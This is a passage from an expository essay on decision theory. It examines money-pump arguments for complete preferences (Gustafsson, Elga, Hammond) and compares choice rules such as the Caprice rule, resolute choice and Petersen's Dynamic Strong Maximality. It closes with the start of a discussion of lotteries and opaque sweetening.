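At node 2, an officer who remembered giving up A could for that reason treat the swap for A- as irrational. This would be consistent with Rational Decomposition, but the premise of Decision-Tree Separability rules it out. Under that premise, the rational status of the options at a node does not depend on any part of the tree that the agent can't reach from there. The officer can no longer get A at node 2. If she had reached a choice between B and A- by any other route, she could rationally have taken A-, so by this premise she can do so here. Gustafsson regards the lost chance of A as a sunk cost.

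Gustafsson considers an alternative in which the officer assumes that her earlier choices were rational. Giving up A made sense only if she was going to keep B, so she must now keep B. He objects that this does not explain why the merits of a past choice should matter to her now. He adds that if she ends up with A-, she will regret the first choice, because that is when she gave up A, which she prefers to A-. In the second choice she gave up only B, which she does not prefer to A-. This is a fair point about an officer who makes both swaps, but one who stops at B has nothing to regret.

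Gustafsson needs his Principle of Future-Choice Independence to cover an agent who makes the first swap and then keeps B. Under this principle, whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent in fact does later. The first swap is irrational if she goes on to take A-, so it is also irrational if she keeps B. In 2016, Gustafsson had held that the swap was blameless if she then kept B.

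The four premises together imply that the officer must keep A at node 1, which is odd. If the colleague offered only to exchange A for B, she could accept. Once he adds a later offer that she is free to decline, she is not permitted to make the first exchange, even if she would decline the second. This seems odder still if she always uses the same tie-breaking rule to settle her gaps and is certain that it will lead her to keep B. Gustafsson grants that the case is puzzling but points out that none of his premises concerns what she expects to do, so her certainty makes no difference. He says that an objection would succeed if the tie-breaking rule made it irrational to take A- at node 2, but that separability rules this out.

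### The remaining premises

The other premises of the completeness argument are less disputed. Gustafsson treats it as a matter of definition that a gap survives some worsening of at least one of the two options. He also assumes that a gap that survives some worsening of one option survives some worsening of the other, because the difficulty of comparing them should work in both directions. The Precaution Money Pump needs this assumption because it includes worse versions of both A and B. The officer's gaps easily satisfy the assumption.

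Gustafsson also has to answer an objection to backward induction. The reasoning above covers nodes that the officer never reaches, and an agent who has already made an irrational choice may have no reason to trust itself to choose rationally afterwards. His proof assumes only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to, at nodes she can reach without an irrational choice. He supposes that she can reach all four nodes this way. Refusing at node 3 would then be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. He repeats the argument for the first three nodes and then the first two, which leaves accepting A- at node 1 as the only rational choice.

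The argument also depends on the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, under which preferences are irrational in every situation if some possible situation would force an agent who has them to violate a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson argues that whether someone is rational should not depend on which situations she happens to face. So the officer's preferences can't be defended on the grounds that anyone is unlikely to offer four carefully arranged swaps. But the situation must be possible, and it may not be if some outcomes can't occur in the required order.

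Aumann doubted that a rational person must have an opinion about situations she will never face. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition to rank two options if one compares them. A calculator can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum, and completeness requires only this kind of ability. This answers the worry about how many rankings a person could hold in mind, but it doesn't address the case of the officer, who has compared A with B and still has no ranking.

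### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) describes a pump, much like the sweetening one, for an agent whose gaps come from imprecise beliefs. Suppose the officer cares only about money here, and can say only that the chance p of an epidemic lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Someone offers her two bets in a row, and she knows that both are coming.

| | Epidemic | No epidemic | Expected value |
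|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | lose 10 | win 15 | 15 − 25p |
| Second bet | win 15 | lose 10 | 25p − 10 |
| Both bets | win 5 | win 5 | 5 |

The first bet is worth from 10 to −5, depending on p, and the second from −5 to 10. She has a preferential gap between accepting and declining each bet, so she may refuse both, though accepting both would have given her a sure 5. Someone with an exact probability never makes the mistake of refusing both. The expected values of the two bets add up to 5 whatever p is, so at least one of them is always positive.

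The officer could avoid the loss by treating her refusal of the first bet as a reason to accept the second. Elga argues against this because, after refusing, she has the same money, beliefs and current offer as someone who never saw the first bet. Since she cares only about money, the same choices should be open to both. This is the separability principle again, and *Money-Pump Arguments* notes that Elga also defends a principle similar to Rational Decomposition.

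The officer can avoid a loss here by following Gustafsson's caution. If she refuses the first bet, she might end up with nothing, which is worse than the sure 5 she could get by accepting. Accepting can't lead to anything she disprefers to a possible result of refusing, so she should accept. She may then accept or refuse the second bet, and neither result is dominated. Elga's bets can therefore lead to a loss for an officer who judges each offer separately, but not for a cautious one.

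### Hammond's derivation without an exploiter

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, derived a complete ranking without assuming that anyone exploits the agent. He considered a rule that specifies the acceptable choices at every choice node of every decision tree, including trees that contain chance events with known probabilities and uncertain events without them. The rule must allow the same choices at a node whether the node starts a tree or lies inside a larger one. The outcomes it allows must depend only on which outcomes are available, not on how the tree arranges them. He proved that choices made by such a rule reveal a complete and transitive ordering that satisfies independence. If the rule also meets a continuity condition, the agent maximises expected utility.

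The completeness in this result follows from the definition of preference, on which X counts as at least as good as Y if the rule accepts X in a choice between the two. The rule always accepts at least one option, so it compares every pair. An officer who may fund either A or B counts as indifferent between them, and her choices between just those two can't show otherwise. The difference between indifference and a preferential gap appears only in the sweetening test, where she would also count as indifferent between B and A+ but would accept only A+ in a choice between A and A+.

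The two conditions rule out this pattern. A, A+ and B can be arranged in three ways so that the agent first either takes one option or moves on to a choice between the other two. Suppose she treats the later choice exactly as she would treat it on its own. The table lists every set of outcomes her rule could then allow, depending on which moves it permits at the first node.

| First choice | Sets of outcomes the rule could allow |
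|---|---|
| A+, or move on to A and B | A+ only; A and B; all three |
| A, or move on to A+ and B | A only; A+ and B; all three |
| B, or move on to A and A+ | B only; A+ only; A+ and B |

The second condition requires the same set in every row, because the same three outcomes are available each time. No set appears in all three rows, so no rule can meet both conditions and leave the officer free to choose either option wherever she has a preferential gap.

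She can keep her gaps by giving up either condition. If she ignores what she has already turned down when choosing at each node, the way the tree arranges her options will affect where she can end up. If she takes it into account, she can allow exactly A+ and B as outcomes in all three trees. In the first tree, she then refuses A after passing up A+, although she would accept A in a simple choice between A and B. This breaks the first condition, which is the same requirement as Decision-Tree Separability.

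Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, quotes the opening of Hammond's paper, which calls the idea that acts are valued by their consequences an "almost unquestioned hypothesis" of modern decision theory. Both the officer who remembers and the officer who doesn't can satisfy that hypothesis, since both may care only about which grant they end up funding. The officer who remembers violates a different requirement, that the choice at a later node not depend on what came before.

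Hammond has since proved a related result about what he calls prerational preferences. A family of preference relations is prerational if and only if each relation is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, and the family as a whole satisfies a further condition on uncertain events.

Gustafsson's argument assumes less than Hammond's, because the Principle of Unexploitability rules out only certain losses, while Hammond's condition requires the same outcomes however the choices are arranged. Johanna Thoma argued in 2020 that money-pump arguments fail if they combine backward induction with Hammond's stronger condition. Backward induction makes sense if an agent always aims to satisfy its preferences over the options it still has, while Hammond's condition makes sense if it aims to satisfy its preferences over the options it had at the start. Gustafsson replies that these two standards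 never conflict for agents who maximise expected utility, so a conflict would count against the agent's preferences. This reply assumes that both standards are binding, but an agent that denies that later choices should be evaluated independently of earlier ones accepts only the standard based on its options at the start.

### What else depends on completeness

Gustafsson's arguments for other axioms of expected utility theory assume completeness. Suppose an agent holds X and prefers X to Y and Y to Z. His money pump for cyclic preferences offers it a slightly worse version of X, then Y, then Z. If the agent prefers Z to X, it predicts that it would accept Z at the end. It would therefore accept Y before that, so it accepts the worse version of X at the start. If it instead has a preferential gap between Z and X, it might keep X at the end, and it need not accept either of the earlier offers.

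An agent with this gap violates transitivity, because it does not like X at least as much as Z. *Money-Pump Arguments* dismisses such cases by citing the argument for completeness, and builds pumps only for the violations without gaps. The argument for independence relies on transitivity. Gustafsson's earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational preferences can be incomplete. By his own account, the argument for continuity is only almost a money-pump argument. If the completeness pump fails, most of the money-pump case for expected utility theory also fails.

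The argument against cycles of strict preference still applies to agents with preferential gaps, because it does not assume completeness. Such an agent can be exploited by a forcing money pump if it prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The person with five forecasters is vulnerable to this pump, but the officer is not.

### The premise that critics reject

If every premise is true, any agent with a preferential gap is irrational, however unlikely it is to meet an exploiter. The argument does not establish which way an agent should complete its preferences, since ranking B above A+ and ranking it below A- are equally safe from the Precaution Money Pump. Gustafsson also does not claim that complete preferences are useful or that agents without them are likely to suffer losses.

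Critics mostly reject Decision-Tree Separability. The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* calls the premise wrong and objects that the whole chain of arguments in Gustafsson's book relies on it. The post draws on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looks best from the start, even at nodes where departing from it would now be better. In Derek Parfit's well-known hitchhiker example, a driver will rescue a stranded man only if she can tell that he will pay her once they reach town. Paying would gain him nothing by then, so a man who considers only what lies ahead would not pay, and the driver leaves him in the desert. A defender of separability can answer that paying is still irrational and that the driver is rewarding irrationality.

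The hitchhiker must do something he would rather not do when the time comes. An officer who remembers what she gave up has an easier task. She only has to keep B at node 2 because she has already turned down A, and she does not prefer A- to B. To fault her, a defender of the argument must hold that someone choosing between two options, neither of which she prefers, may not take her own earlier choices into account. Gustafsson defends separability at length against resolute choice, the view that an agent may make a plan and stick to it.

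## Which choice rules protect an agent without filling its gaps?

What an agent with preferential gaps loses depends on the rule it uses to choose between options its preferences don't rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes cases in which a series of choices serves a person badly even though each choice seems well suited to her concerns. Both basic pumps can do this to the grant officer. A rule protects her if it keeps her from ending up with A- in the souring pump or A in the sweetening pump. It leaves her gaps in place if she may still choose either B or A+.

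In the last section's analysis, the rule that judges each offer separately by maximality did worst. Handfield, in *Decisions, history, and incommensurate value*, says that prominent rules for choosing under uncertainty with incomplete preferences permit "manifestly irrational sequences of choice". He turns to strategies that depend on the agent's history, such as keeping the status quo.

### Keeping what you have

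An officer who follows the status-quo rule, Bewley's inertia, trades only for something she strictly prefers to what she holds. Since her preferences are transitive, she ends up with either what she started with or something she prefers to it. No series of offers can take her from A to A-, even if every offer comes as a surprise. To follow the rule, she only has to remember what she holds now.

The rule fails in the sweetening pump, because the officer refuses to trade A for B and so never gets the chance of A+. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, whose committee members veto trades in this way, Thornley calls this a myopic veto rule and points out the dominated result. Foresight alone doesn't fix the problem. The officer knows that if she held B, she would refuse to trade it for A+, since she has a gap between the two. She therefore expects that giving up A would leave her with B, which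 she does not prefer to A, so she keeps A. The loss can be large. She would refuse to trade B even for a clinic scoring (60, 6), because B scores 7 for education.

She does better if her status quo is a plan instead of a grant. Suppose she starts with the plan of refusing every trade and switches only to a plan whose result she strictly prefers. In the sweetening pump, she switches to the plan of trading twice, which ends in A+. When she reaches B, her plan already includes the trade for A+, and she doesn't prefer to stop there. In the souring pump, she doesn't strictly prefer any other plan's result to A, so she keeps A. This version avoids both losses, but she has to remember a plan and let it determine her later choices.

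The subtitle of Michael Mandler's 2004 article *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* gives changing preferences and incomplete preferences as two possible explanations for people's habit of keeping what they have. A person might come to prefer whichever of A and B she owns, and so refuse to swap either for the other. An officer with a gap who follows the status-quo rule would do the same. But a person whose preferences change in this way may have a complete ranking at every moment, and so no gap to protect.

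### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley has proposed another policy, under which an agent never chooses an option it strictly disprefers to one it has turned down. An officer who gives up A for B then refuses A-. She is free to make the first trade, and she doesn't need a status quo. In Hammond's tree, one node offers A- or B and the other offers B- or A. There she has to count every option at the node she passes up as turned down. If she goes to the node with A- and B, she has turned down A, so she can't take A- and must choose B.

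This policy depends only on which options the agent has already turned down. An officer who keeps A at the start of the sweetening pump has not yet turned down A+, so the policy permits the dominated result.

The Caprice rule removes this vulnerability. Brian Weatherson proposed it for agents with imprecise probabilities, and Thornley restated it for agents with incomplete preferences. The agent may choose freely across a gap, as long as its choices as a whole do not form a dominated plan. The officer can end the souring pump with A or B and the sweetening pump with B or A+.

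| How the officer chooses | Souring pump can end in | Sweetening pump can end in |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each offer separately by maximality | A, B or A- | A, B or A+ |
| Status-quo rule, applied to what she holds | A | A |
| Gustafsson's precautionary reasoning | A | B or A+ |
| Never takes less than she turned down | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Caprice rule | A or B | B or A+ |

When an agent is offered Elga's two bets, worth 15 − 25p and 25p − 10 if the chance of an epidemic is p, the Caprice rule lets her accept either or both and forbids only refusing both. A stricter rule, which requires a single probability to support the whole series of choices, permits the same three plans. Accepting only the first bet is best if p is at most 0.4, accepting both is best from 0.4 to 0.6, and accepting only the second is best from 0.6 upwards. The two rules can disagree elsewhere, just as maximality and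 E-admissibility do. If she can either fund proposal Z, which scores (4, 4), or go on to choose between proposals scoring (10, 0) and (0, 10), only the Caprice rule lets her fund Z.

The rule also defeats Gustafsson's Precaution Money Pump, which offers the officer A-, A--, B and B- in turn and lets her keep A if she refuses them all. She accepted A- at once for fear of what she might accept later. If she knows that she follows the Caprice rule, she no longer has that reason to accept, because she will not take A-- after refusing A-, or B- after refusing B. So she refuses the first two offers and ends up with B or A.

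### Making a plan and sticking to it

A resolute agent chooses the plan it likes best at the start and carries it out, even where it would choose differently if it considered only what lay ahead. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) notes that such an agent can always secure an undominated plan.

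Resolution demands a lot from an agent with cyclic preferences. Gustafsson's pump offers such an agent a slightly worse version of X, then Y, then Z. To keep X, the agent must refuse Z at the end, although it prefers Z to X. Every other plan also conflicts with one of its preferences. The agent also has trouble picking a plan, since whatever result a plan leads to, it prefers another available one. *Money-Pump Arguments* considers a substitute for maximality that would rule out only the worse version of X and allow X, Y and Z, but an agent that picks any of these three still has to override a strict preference on the way.

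The officer never has to do this. Suppose she adopts a plan p and doesn't strictly prefer any other available plan's result to p's. The results still open to her at a later node were all open to her at the start, so she doesn't strictly prefer any of them to the result of p. Her preferences therefore always permit her to carry on with p, and the plan only decides between options that they leave open. The argument extends to trees with chance events if her preferences satisfy independence and the odds don't depend on her plan. If she strictly preferred to change course at a node she had some chance of reaching, then by independence, at the start she would have preferred a plan that included the change.

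The usual doubt about resolute choice is whether anyone can carry it out. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* calls this a fundamental problem and models the agent at different times as separate selves playing a game. Sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts its later choices and plans around them, is the solution the selves reach without cooperating. It is credible because no self gains by departing from it, whereas a resolute plan may need a later self to cooperate against its own wishes. But when the officer plans to stop at B, her later self has no wish to depart from the plan, though it would be equally content with A-. The plan only requires it to break a tie in the plan's favour.

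### Why dropping independence is different

In *Decision Theory Without 'Independence' or Without 'Ordering'* (1988), where "ordering" means a complete and transitive ranking, Teddy Seidenfeld argued that agents who keep a complete ranking but violate independence fall into a kind of incoherence in sequential choices, while agents who drop completeness and keep independence, as in Levi's theory, need not. To test for this, he replaces an option late in a decision tree with one that the agent likes exactly as much. The agent's choice at the start should stay the same.

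Suppose the chance of an epidemic is between 0.3 and 0.7. One bet pays 10 if an epidemic comes, and another pays 10 if it doesn't. An agent of the kind Gilboa and Schmeidler described values each bet at its lowest expected value, 3, so it is indifferent between either bet and a sure 3. But it values a fair coin toss between the bets at 5, because the toss gives it an even chance of 10 whether or not an epidemic comes. It therefore chooses the toss over a sure 4. If a sure 3 replaces each bet, the toss is worth only 3, and the agent chooses the sure 4 instead. It fails Seidenfeld's test because replacing the bets with something it values equally changes its choice.

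This can also leave the agent worse off. Suppose that once the coin has landed, it can swap its bet for a sure 3.5. It would do so, because it now values the bet at 3. If it foresees the swap, it takes the sure 4 at the start, although it would prefer to toss the coin and keep the bet. It could keep the bet only by acting against a strict preference after the toss.

An officer with the same range of probabilities has a gap between the bet and any sure sum between 3 and 7. She prefers tossing the coin and keeping the bet to taking the sure 4, because that plan is worth 5 under every probability in her range. After the toss, she can keep the bet without acting against any preference, but she could also take the 3.5, which would leave her worse off than the sure 4. Seidenfeld claims that dropping completeness need not cause trouble, and whether it does depends on the officer's rule for choosing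 across the gap.

McClennen objected that the substitution test begs the question, since anyone who rejects independence has reason to reject the test too. Seidenfeld tried to derive the test from backward induction, and Rabinowicz argued in 1997 that the derivation fails. This dispute is about agents who violate independence, so it does not affect the claim that an agent with preference gaps can pass the test.

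### Strong maximality and Petersen's rule

The Caprice rule specifies which result an agent should avoid, but not how it should compare plans at each node. Sami Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality specifies how to compare them, and it doesn't require transitive preferences. It builds on a rule by Richard Bradley, who thinks that choice based on preference must meet two conditions. An agent must not choose an option when it strictly prefers another available one, and if it is indifferent between two available options, it must treat both as permissible or neither.

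Maximality can break the condition about indifference when preferences are intransitive. Bradley's teacher ranks Ann above Bob and Bob equal to Carol, but leaves Ann and Carol unranked. If she has one prize to give, maximality lets her give it to Carol, because she ranks nobody above Carol. Yet it doesn't let her give it to Bob, whom she ranks equal to Carol. Strong maximality removes such options in rounds. For a set of options S, let

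E₀ = all x in S such that y ≻ x for some y in S,
Eₖ₊₁ = all x in S such that x ∼ y for some y in Eₖ.

An option is strongly maximal if it belongs to none of the sets E₀, E₁, E₂, …. In the teacher's case, the rule eliminates Bob first, which leads it to eliminate Carol too, so Ann gets the prize. Bradley proves that, with finitely many alternatives, the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. For transitive preferences, strong maximality and maximality coincide, because if x ∼ y and z ≻ y, then transitivity gives z ≻ x, so maximality already excludes x.

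The officer's preferences are transitive, so strong maximality alone doesn't help her in the souring pump. Once she holds B and can swap it for A-, both options are strongly maximal. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, adds a condition about the past. The agent looks at the plans that are acceptable now and picks one that was not strictly dominated earlier. To put this in symbols, let S(n) be the set of strongly maximal plans among those still available at node n. A plan p is permissible at n exactly when

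(a) p is in S(n), and
(b) no plan q in S(n) was also in S(m) at any earlier node m where p was not.

In the souring pump, B is strongly maximal at the first node and A- is not, because the officer prefers A to A-. Condition (b) therefore requires her to keep B at the second node. In the sweetening pump, she prefers A+ to A, so condition (a) rules out keeping A at the first node. She must trade A for B, and may then keep B or trade it for A+, because both were acceptable at the first node. Condition (b) matters only when several plans pass condition (a), so DSM never requires an agent to act against a strict preference.

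### What Petersen proved

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either. The conditions for being opportunistic depend on how an agent deals with its own future choices, so he gives separate results for different kinds of agent.

| Kind of agent | Rule | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic: judges each choice by itself | Strong maximality | Unexploitable | Certainty |
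| Naive: picks a plan and reconsiders it at every node | DSM | Opportunistic | Certainty, or uncertainty where the odds don't depend on later plans |
| Sophisticated: predicts its own later choices | Strong maximality | Opportunism can fail | Even under certainty |
| Sophisticated | DSM | Opportunistic | Certainty or uncertainty |
| Resolute: keeps to its first plan | Any rule that picks an undominated plan | Opportunistic | None beyond keeping to the plan |

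All the results assume Suzumura consistency, which rules out preference cycles that contain a strict preference. This alone protects the myopic agent from forcing pumps, because a forcing pump has to lead the agent round such a cycle. If a pump passes through a gap, the agent could have chosen otherwise there, so the pump isn't forcing. The guarantee is modest, since the myopic officer can still move from A to A-.

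Petersen proves that the naive agent has what he calls strong dynamic consistency. A plan the agent accepts now remains acceptable as the agent proceeds, and any continuation it accepts later was acceptable before. Under certainty, the agent can reach all the strongly maximal outcomes and no others. He calls this result unsurprising, and it resembles the argument above that the officer's plan only breaks ties.

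Under uncertainty, the naive agent is protected only if the chance of each event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The case of Parfit's hitchhiker breaks this condition, because the driver is more likely to rescue him if he is going to pay. A naive hitchhiker would plan to pay, reach town, reconsider and keep his money. Complete preferences wouldn't help him, and Petersen notes that the same condition applies to agents with complete preferences.

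A sophisticated agent doesn't need this condition, because it considers only plans it would carry out. But a sophisticated hitchhiker still isn't rescued, because he foresees that he won't pay, so the plan of being rescued and paying isn't feasible for him. The theorem guarantees the best of the feasible plans, which can be worse than what a resolute agent gets.

Sophisticated choice also needs a way to handle nodes where the agent has a gap or is indifferent, because backward induction can't predict its choice there. Petersen uses a procedure from Rabinowicz (1995), which splits the tree into cases, one for each option the agent might take at such a node. The agent solves each case and then picks its favourite among the solutions.

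This procedure can go wrong with plain strong maximality. Petersen attributes this to backward induction comparing options locally, while strong maximality violates a condition called Set Expansion. The condition says that if two options are both acceptable in a set, and one of them is still acceptable after more options are added, then so is the other. The officer's choices violate it because she accepts both B and A- when they are the only two options, but accepts B and not A- once A is also available. Someone who compares only B and A- would miss that A- is unacceptable when A is available.

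Splitting the problem into cases can mislead when preferences are intransitive. Suppose the teacher can give the prize to Ann now or move on to a choice between Bob and Carol. If she would pick Bob, she prefers to give it to Ann now. If she would pick Carol, she has no preference between stopping and moving on. Solving the two cases separately leaves both Ann and Carol as possible winners, but strong maximality, applied to all three pupils, allows only Ann. Petersen proves that backward induction with DSM always ends in a strongly maximal outcome under certainty, and extends the consistency result to uncertainty. The Oxford Talks abstract *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps* also states that backward induction with ordinary maximality does not guarantee dynamic consistency, even if the agent's preferences contain no cycles.

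The proofs cover only finite trees and preferences that stay the same throughout. Petersen builds on a representation theorem for agents whose beliefs and values may both be imprecise, but he assumes precise beliefs to simplify the analysis. The results for uncertainty therefore apply to gaps like the officer's between health and education, but not directly to Elga's bets, where the gap comes from imprecise probabilities. The PhilPeople abstract of his journal article, *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*, describes a narrower target, the most permissive choice rule of its kind for an agent whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

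### Should past choices count?

Every rule that lets the officer trade A for B and then refuse A- makes her later choice depend on what she has given up. Gustafsson's premise of Decision-Tree Separability excludes this dependence.

A resolute agent can say that adopting a plan changes its preferences, so that an officer who has given up A now prefers B to A-. Her preferences then depend on her history, which is a fault under the premise, and she has filled a gap, if only for the moment. Alternatively, the agent can say that its preferences stay the same and it just acts on the plan. An agent with cyclic preferences would then have to do something it disprefers, and it is hard to see why it should if doing so leads to nothing better for it. The officer's choice is easier to defend, because only the way she picks across the gap depends on the past.

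Bradley's account of choice allows this. He distinguishes what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent actually does. He thinks a choice between permitted options has to be explained by something else, such as how someone framed the choice or which option stood out. The memory of a forgone clinic could also explain such a choice. The officer could say that A- would have been a rational choice at the second node and that she never takes it.

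Gustafsson's other premises then imply that the agent's trade of A for B is irrational, even though she goes on to keep B. But she loses nothing by her own preferences, so the verdict gives her no practical reason to fill her gap. Someone who thinks money pumps matter because of the losses they cause has little reason to side with Gustafsson, but the objection still stands for someone who regards the pumps only as a test of whether preferences are coherent.

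Thornley replies that the charge of irrationality hardly matters for an artificial agent that can stick to a plan. This reply is part of a project he calls constructive decision theory, which uses ideas from decision theory to design and train artificial agents. He thinks it undeniable that an agent can stick to a plan, and concludes that money pumps give it no reason to fill its gaps in advance, provided designers can train agents to be resolute. So not every agent with gaps must suffer losses, but one without this training may still judge each offer separately and lose.

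### Memory and foresight

These rules require an agent to keep some record of its past choices. An expected-utility maximiser with stable preferences can ignore the past, because the best continuation from any node is also part of the best plan from the start, provided that the odds don't depend on its plans. But if the officer forgets at the second node that she gave up A, she is back to picking at random between B and A-.

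The record can be short. A resolute officer needs to record only her plan, such as "stop at B" in the souring pump. If she follows Thornley's policy, she needs a list of the options she has turned down, but she can leave out most of them. Once she has refused a clinic scoring (6, 2), she needn't record that she also refused one scoring (5, 1), because anything worse than (5, 1) is also worse than (6, 2).

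Planning is harder. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* points out that any cooperation between an agent's successive selves breaks separability, and that dynamic programming is then at best an auxiliary tool. Dynamic programming solves each part of a tree once, starting from the end, without comparing whole plans. Suppose the officer faces five rounds, each with a choice between two options followed by a chance event with two outcomes. The tree has 341 choice nodes but more than two billion plans. She doesn't have to list them all, because if one way of continuing from a node is strictly worse than another, independence lets her discard it along with every plan that includes it. But she may have to keep many continuations at each node, whereas an agent with a complete ranking would keep one.

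She may also be wrong about the decision tree. Suppose she thinks that trading A for B is the only offer, keeps A, and then learns that she could have traded B for A+. Petersen attributes this loss to her ignorance, since an agent that was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake. An agent that ranked B above A would have avoided the loss, but only by luck, because its ranking did not depend on the hidden offer.

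An unexpected option can also appear after the trade. Suppose the officer swaps A for B, thinking that nothing else is on offer, and a colleague then proposes A-. Her original plan doesn't cover this case, but Petersen's extension, Global-DSM, does. Under this rule, an agent with transitive preferences must never pick an option if it knew that it could have had something better earlier, so she refuses A-. The rule ignores new options on branches that she can no longer reach, because comparing her current options with those could leave her with no permitted choice. Thornley's simpler policy also has her refuse A-, and she can follow it without any idea of what will come next.

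## Do risky choices make a stronger case against gaps?

An agent can escape money pumps by taking its earlier choices into account. A single choice between lotteries involves no earlier choices, so a conflict in that choice would be harder to avoid. Several philosophers have looked for such a conflict, starting from a puzzle about two boxes.

### Two boxes and a coin

The puzzle comes from Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). In the grant officer's version, a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the plans for clinic A, and the other box holds the plans for school programme B. A donor then pays to improve whichever project is in the second box by a point on each measure. The officer must choose one box and fund the project in it without knowing how the coin landed.

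| | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain box | A (6, 2) | B (2, 7) | (4, 4.5) |
| Sweetened box | B+ (3, 8) | A+ (7, 3) | (5, 5.5) |

Philosophers call such cases opaque sweetening. The sweetened box looks like the obvious choice because it offers improved versions of the same two projects with the same chances. This judgement rests on stochastic dominance. Under this principle, an agent should prefer lottery G to lottery H if, for every outcome X, G is at least as likely as H to yield something at least as good as X, and for some X it is more likely. Each box gives the officer a half chance of something at least as good as A and a half chance of something at least as good as B, but only the sweetened box gives her any chance of something at least as good as A+ or B+.

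But if the coin landed heads, she is choosing between A and B+, and if it landed tails, between B and A+. She has a gap in both cases, so she knows that she would not prefer the sweetened box if she could see inside. This is the reasoning behind statewise maximality. A state is one way the world might turn out, such as the coin landing heads. The principle permits an agent not to prefer G to H if there is no state in which it would prefer G's outcome to H's. Under this principle, the officer may take either box.

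The two principles can't conflict if preferences are complete and transitive. If an officer with a complete ranking didn't prefer the sweetened box in either state, she would like A at least as much as B+, and B at least as much as A+. Since she also prefers B+ to B and A+ to A, her preferences would form a cycle, which transitivity rules out.

### The case for the plain box

Hare rejects the statewise principle. Miriam Schoenfield defended a version of it in 2014, as did Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield. Ralf Bader argued in 2018 that it should give way to stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reach the same conclusion in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), after examining two arguments for the plain box.

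One argument is that the officer may defer to her better-informed self, who would have no preference for the sweetened box. Francis and Gustafsson reply that such deference fails in simpler cases. Suppose one box holds A+ on heads and A on tails, and the other holds A on heads and A+ on tails. The officer knows that she won't be indifferent once she has looked, but she should be indifferent now. Limiting deference to attitudes that settle what to choose doesn't help either. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that one of the bets will turn out better than not betting, yet it may be irrational to bet. A defender of the argument would have to explain why a lack of preference, in particular, deserves deference.

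The other argument is that the whole purpose of choosing well between gambles is to get outcomes one prefers, and the sweetened box can't give the officer anything she prefers to what the plain box would have given her. Francis and Gustafsson object that this treats as neutral every state where she has a gap. She should then prefer one gamble to another whenever she prefers its outcome in one state and is indifferent or has a gap in the others. They call this stronger principle Strict Statewise Maximality, and it leads to a cycle in an example with three gambles over three equally likely states.

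| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

Gamble 1 has the preferred outcome over gamble 2 in the first state, and neither outcome is preferred in the other states. Gamble 2 compares with gamble 3 in the same way, as does gamble 3 with gamble 1. Yet all three offer equal chances of A+, A and B. A defender of the plain box could accept the permission and reject the stronger principle, as Ryan Doody does, but Francis and Gustafsson think that his reasons for permitting the choice are also reasons for the preference.

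They also doubt that a gap makes a state neutral. With the sweetened box, the officer loses 3 points of health and gains 6 of education on heads, and gains 5 of health and loses 4 of education on tails. Neither result settles which project she prefers, but she cares about all these points, and on average she gains one point on each measure.

Their positive argument begins with a choice that involves no gap. Let N be an empty plot that scores (0, 0). The officer should not care whether she gets A on heads and N on tails or the reverse, and the same goes for B and N. They then use four gambles over three equally likely states.

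| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | N |
| Second | N | B | A |
| Third | B | N | A |
| Fourth | B | A | N |

Each row swaps N with one project from the row above and leaves the remaining state unchanged. Francis and Gustafsson assume the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets the officer ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. She must then be indifferent between each row and the next and, by transitivity, between the first and the last. The first and last rows both yield N in the third state, so she can ignore that state too. She is therefore indifferent between a plain box that holds A on heads and B on tails and one that holds the reverse. The sweetened box is better in both states than a plain box that holds B on heads and A on tails.

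Anyone who resists this argument must reject one of its general assumptions or hold that it matters whether heads or tails brings the clinic rather than the empty plot. But the conclusion does not remove the gap between A and B. An officer who prefers a lottery when its expected utility is higher under every weighting of health and education takes the sweetened box and can still keep the gap. Gustafsson thinks money pumps show that gaps are irrational, but here he argues only about what follows if they are not.

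### When no outcome of the better lottery is better

The coin toss between proposals C (10, 0) and D (0, 10) raises a harder problem. Its average scores are (5, 5), so it beats Z (4, 4), yet the officer prefers neither C nor D to Z. Lederman (2023) gives a similar case about apples and oranges in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, and remarks that the consumer "will not take the lottery home with them".

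The principle at work is Negative Dominance, under which an agent should prefer lottery G to lottery H only if it prefers some possible outcome of G to some possible outcome of H. For complete preferences this is hardly disputable, because it only rules out preferring G to H when H's worst outcome is at least as good as G's best. The principle is weaker than statewise maximality because it compares every outcome of one lottery with every outcome of the other. It therefore permits a preference for the sweetened box, which might yield A+, over the plain box, which might yield A.

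Lederman shows that the conflict arises even if the officer averages only when one of the two scores is fixed, provided that she accepts independence. This addresses the concern that her preference for the toss comes from averaging her scores, which discards information about how they are combined. A toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) also averages (5, 5), but it could give her an outcome she prefers to Z. With Z at (4, 4), his proof runs as follows.

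1. She is indifferent between Z and an even toss between (0, 4) and (8, 4), which differ only in health. She is also indifferent between Z and a toss between (4, 0) and (4, 8).
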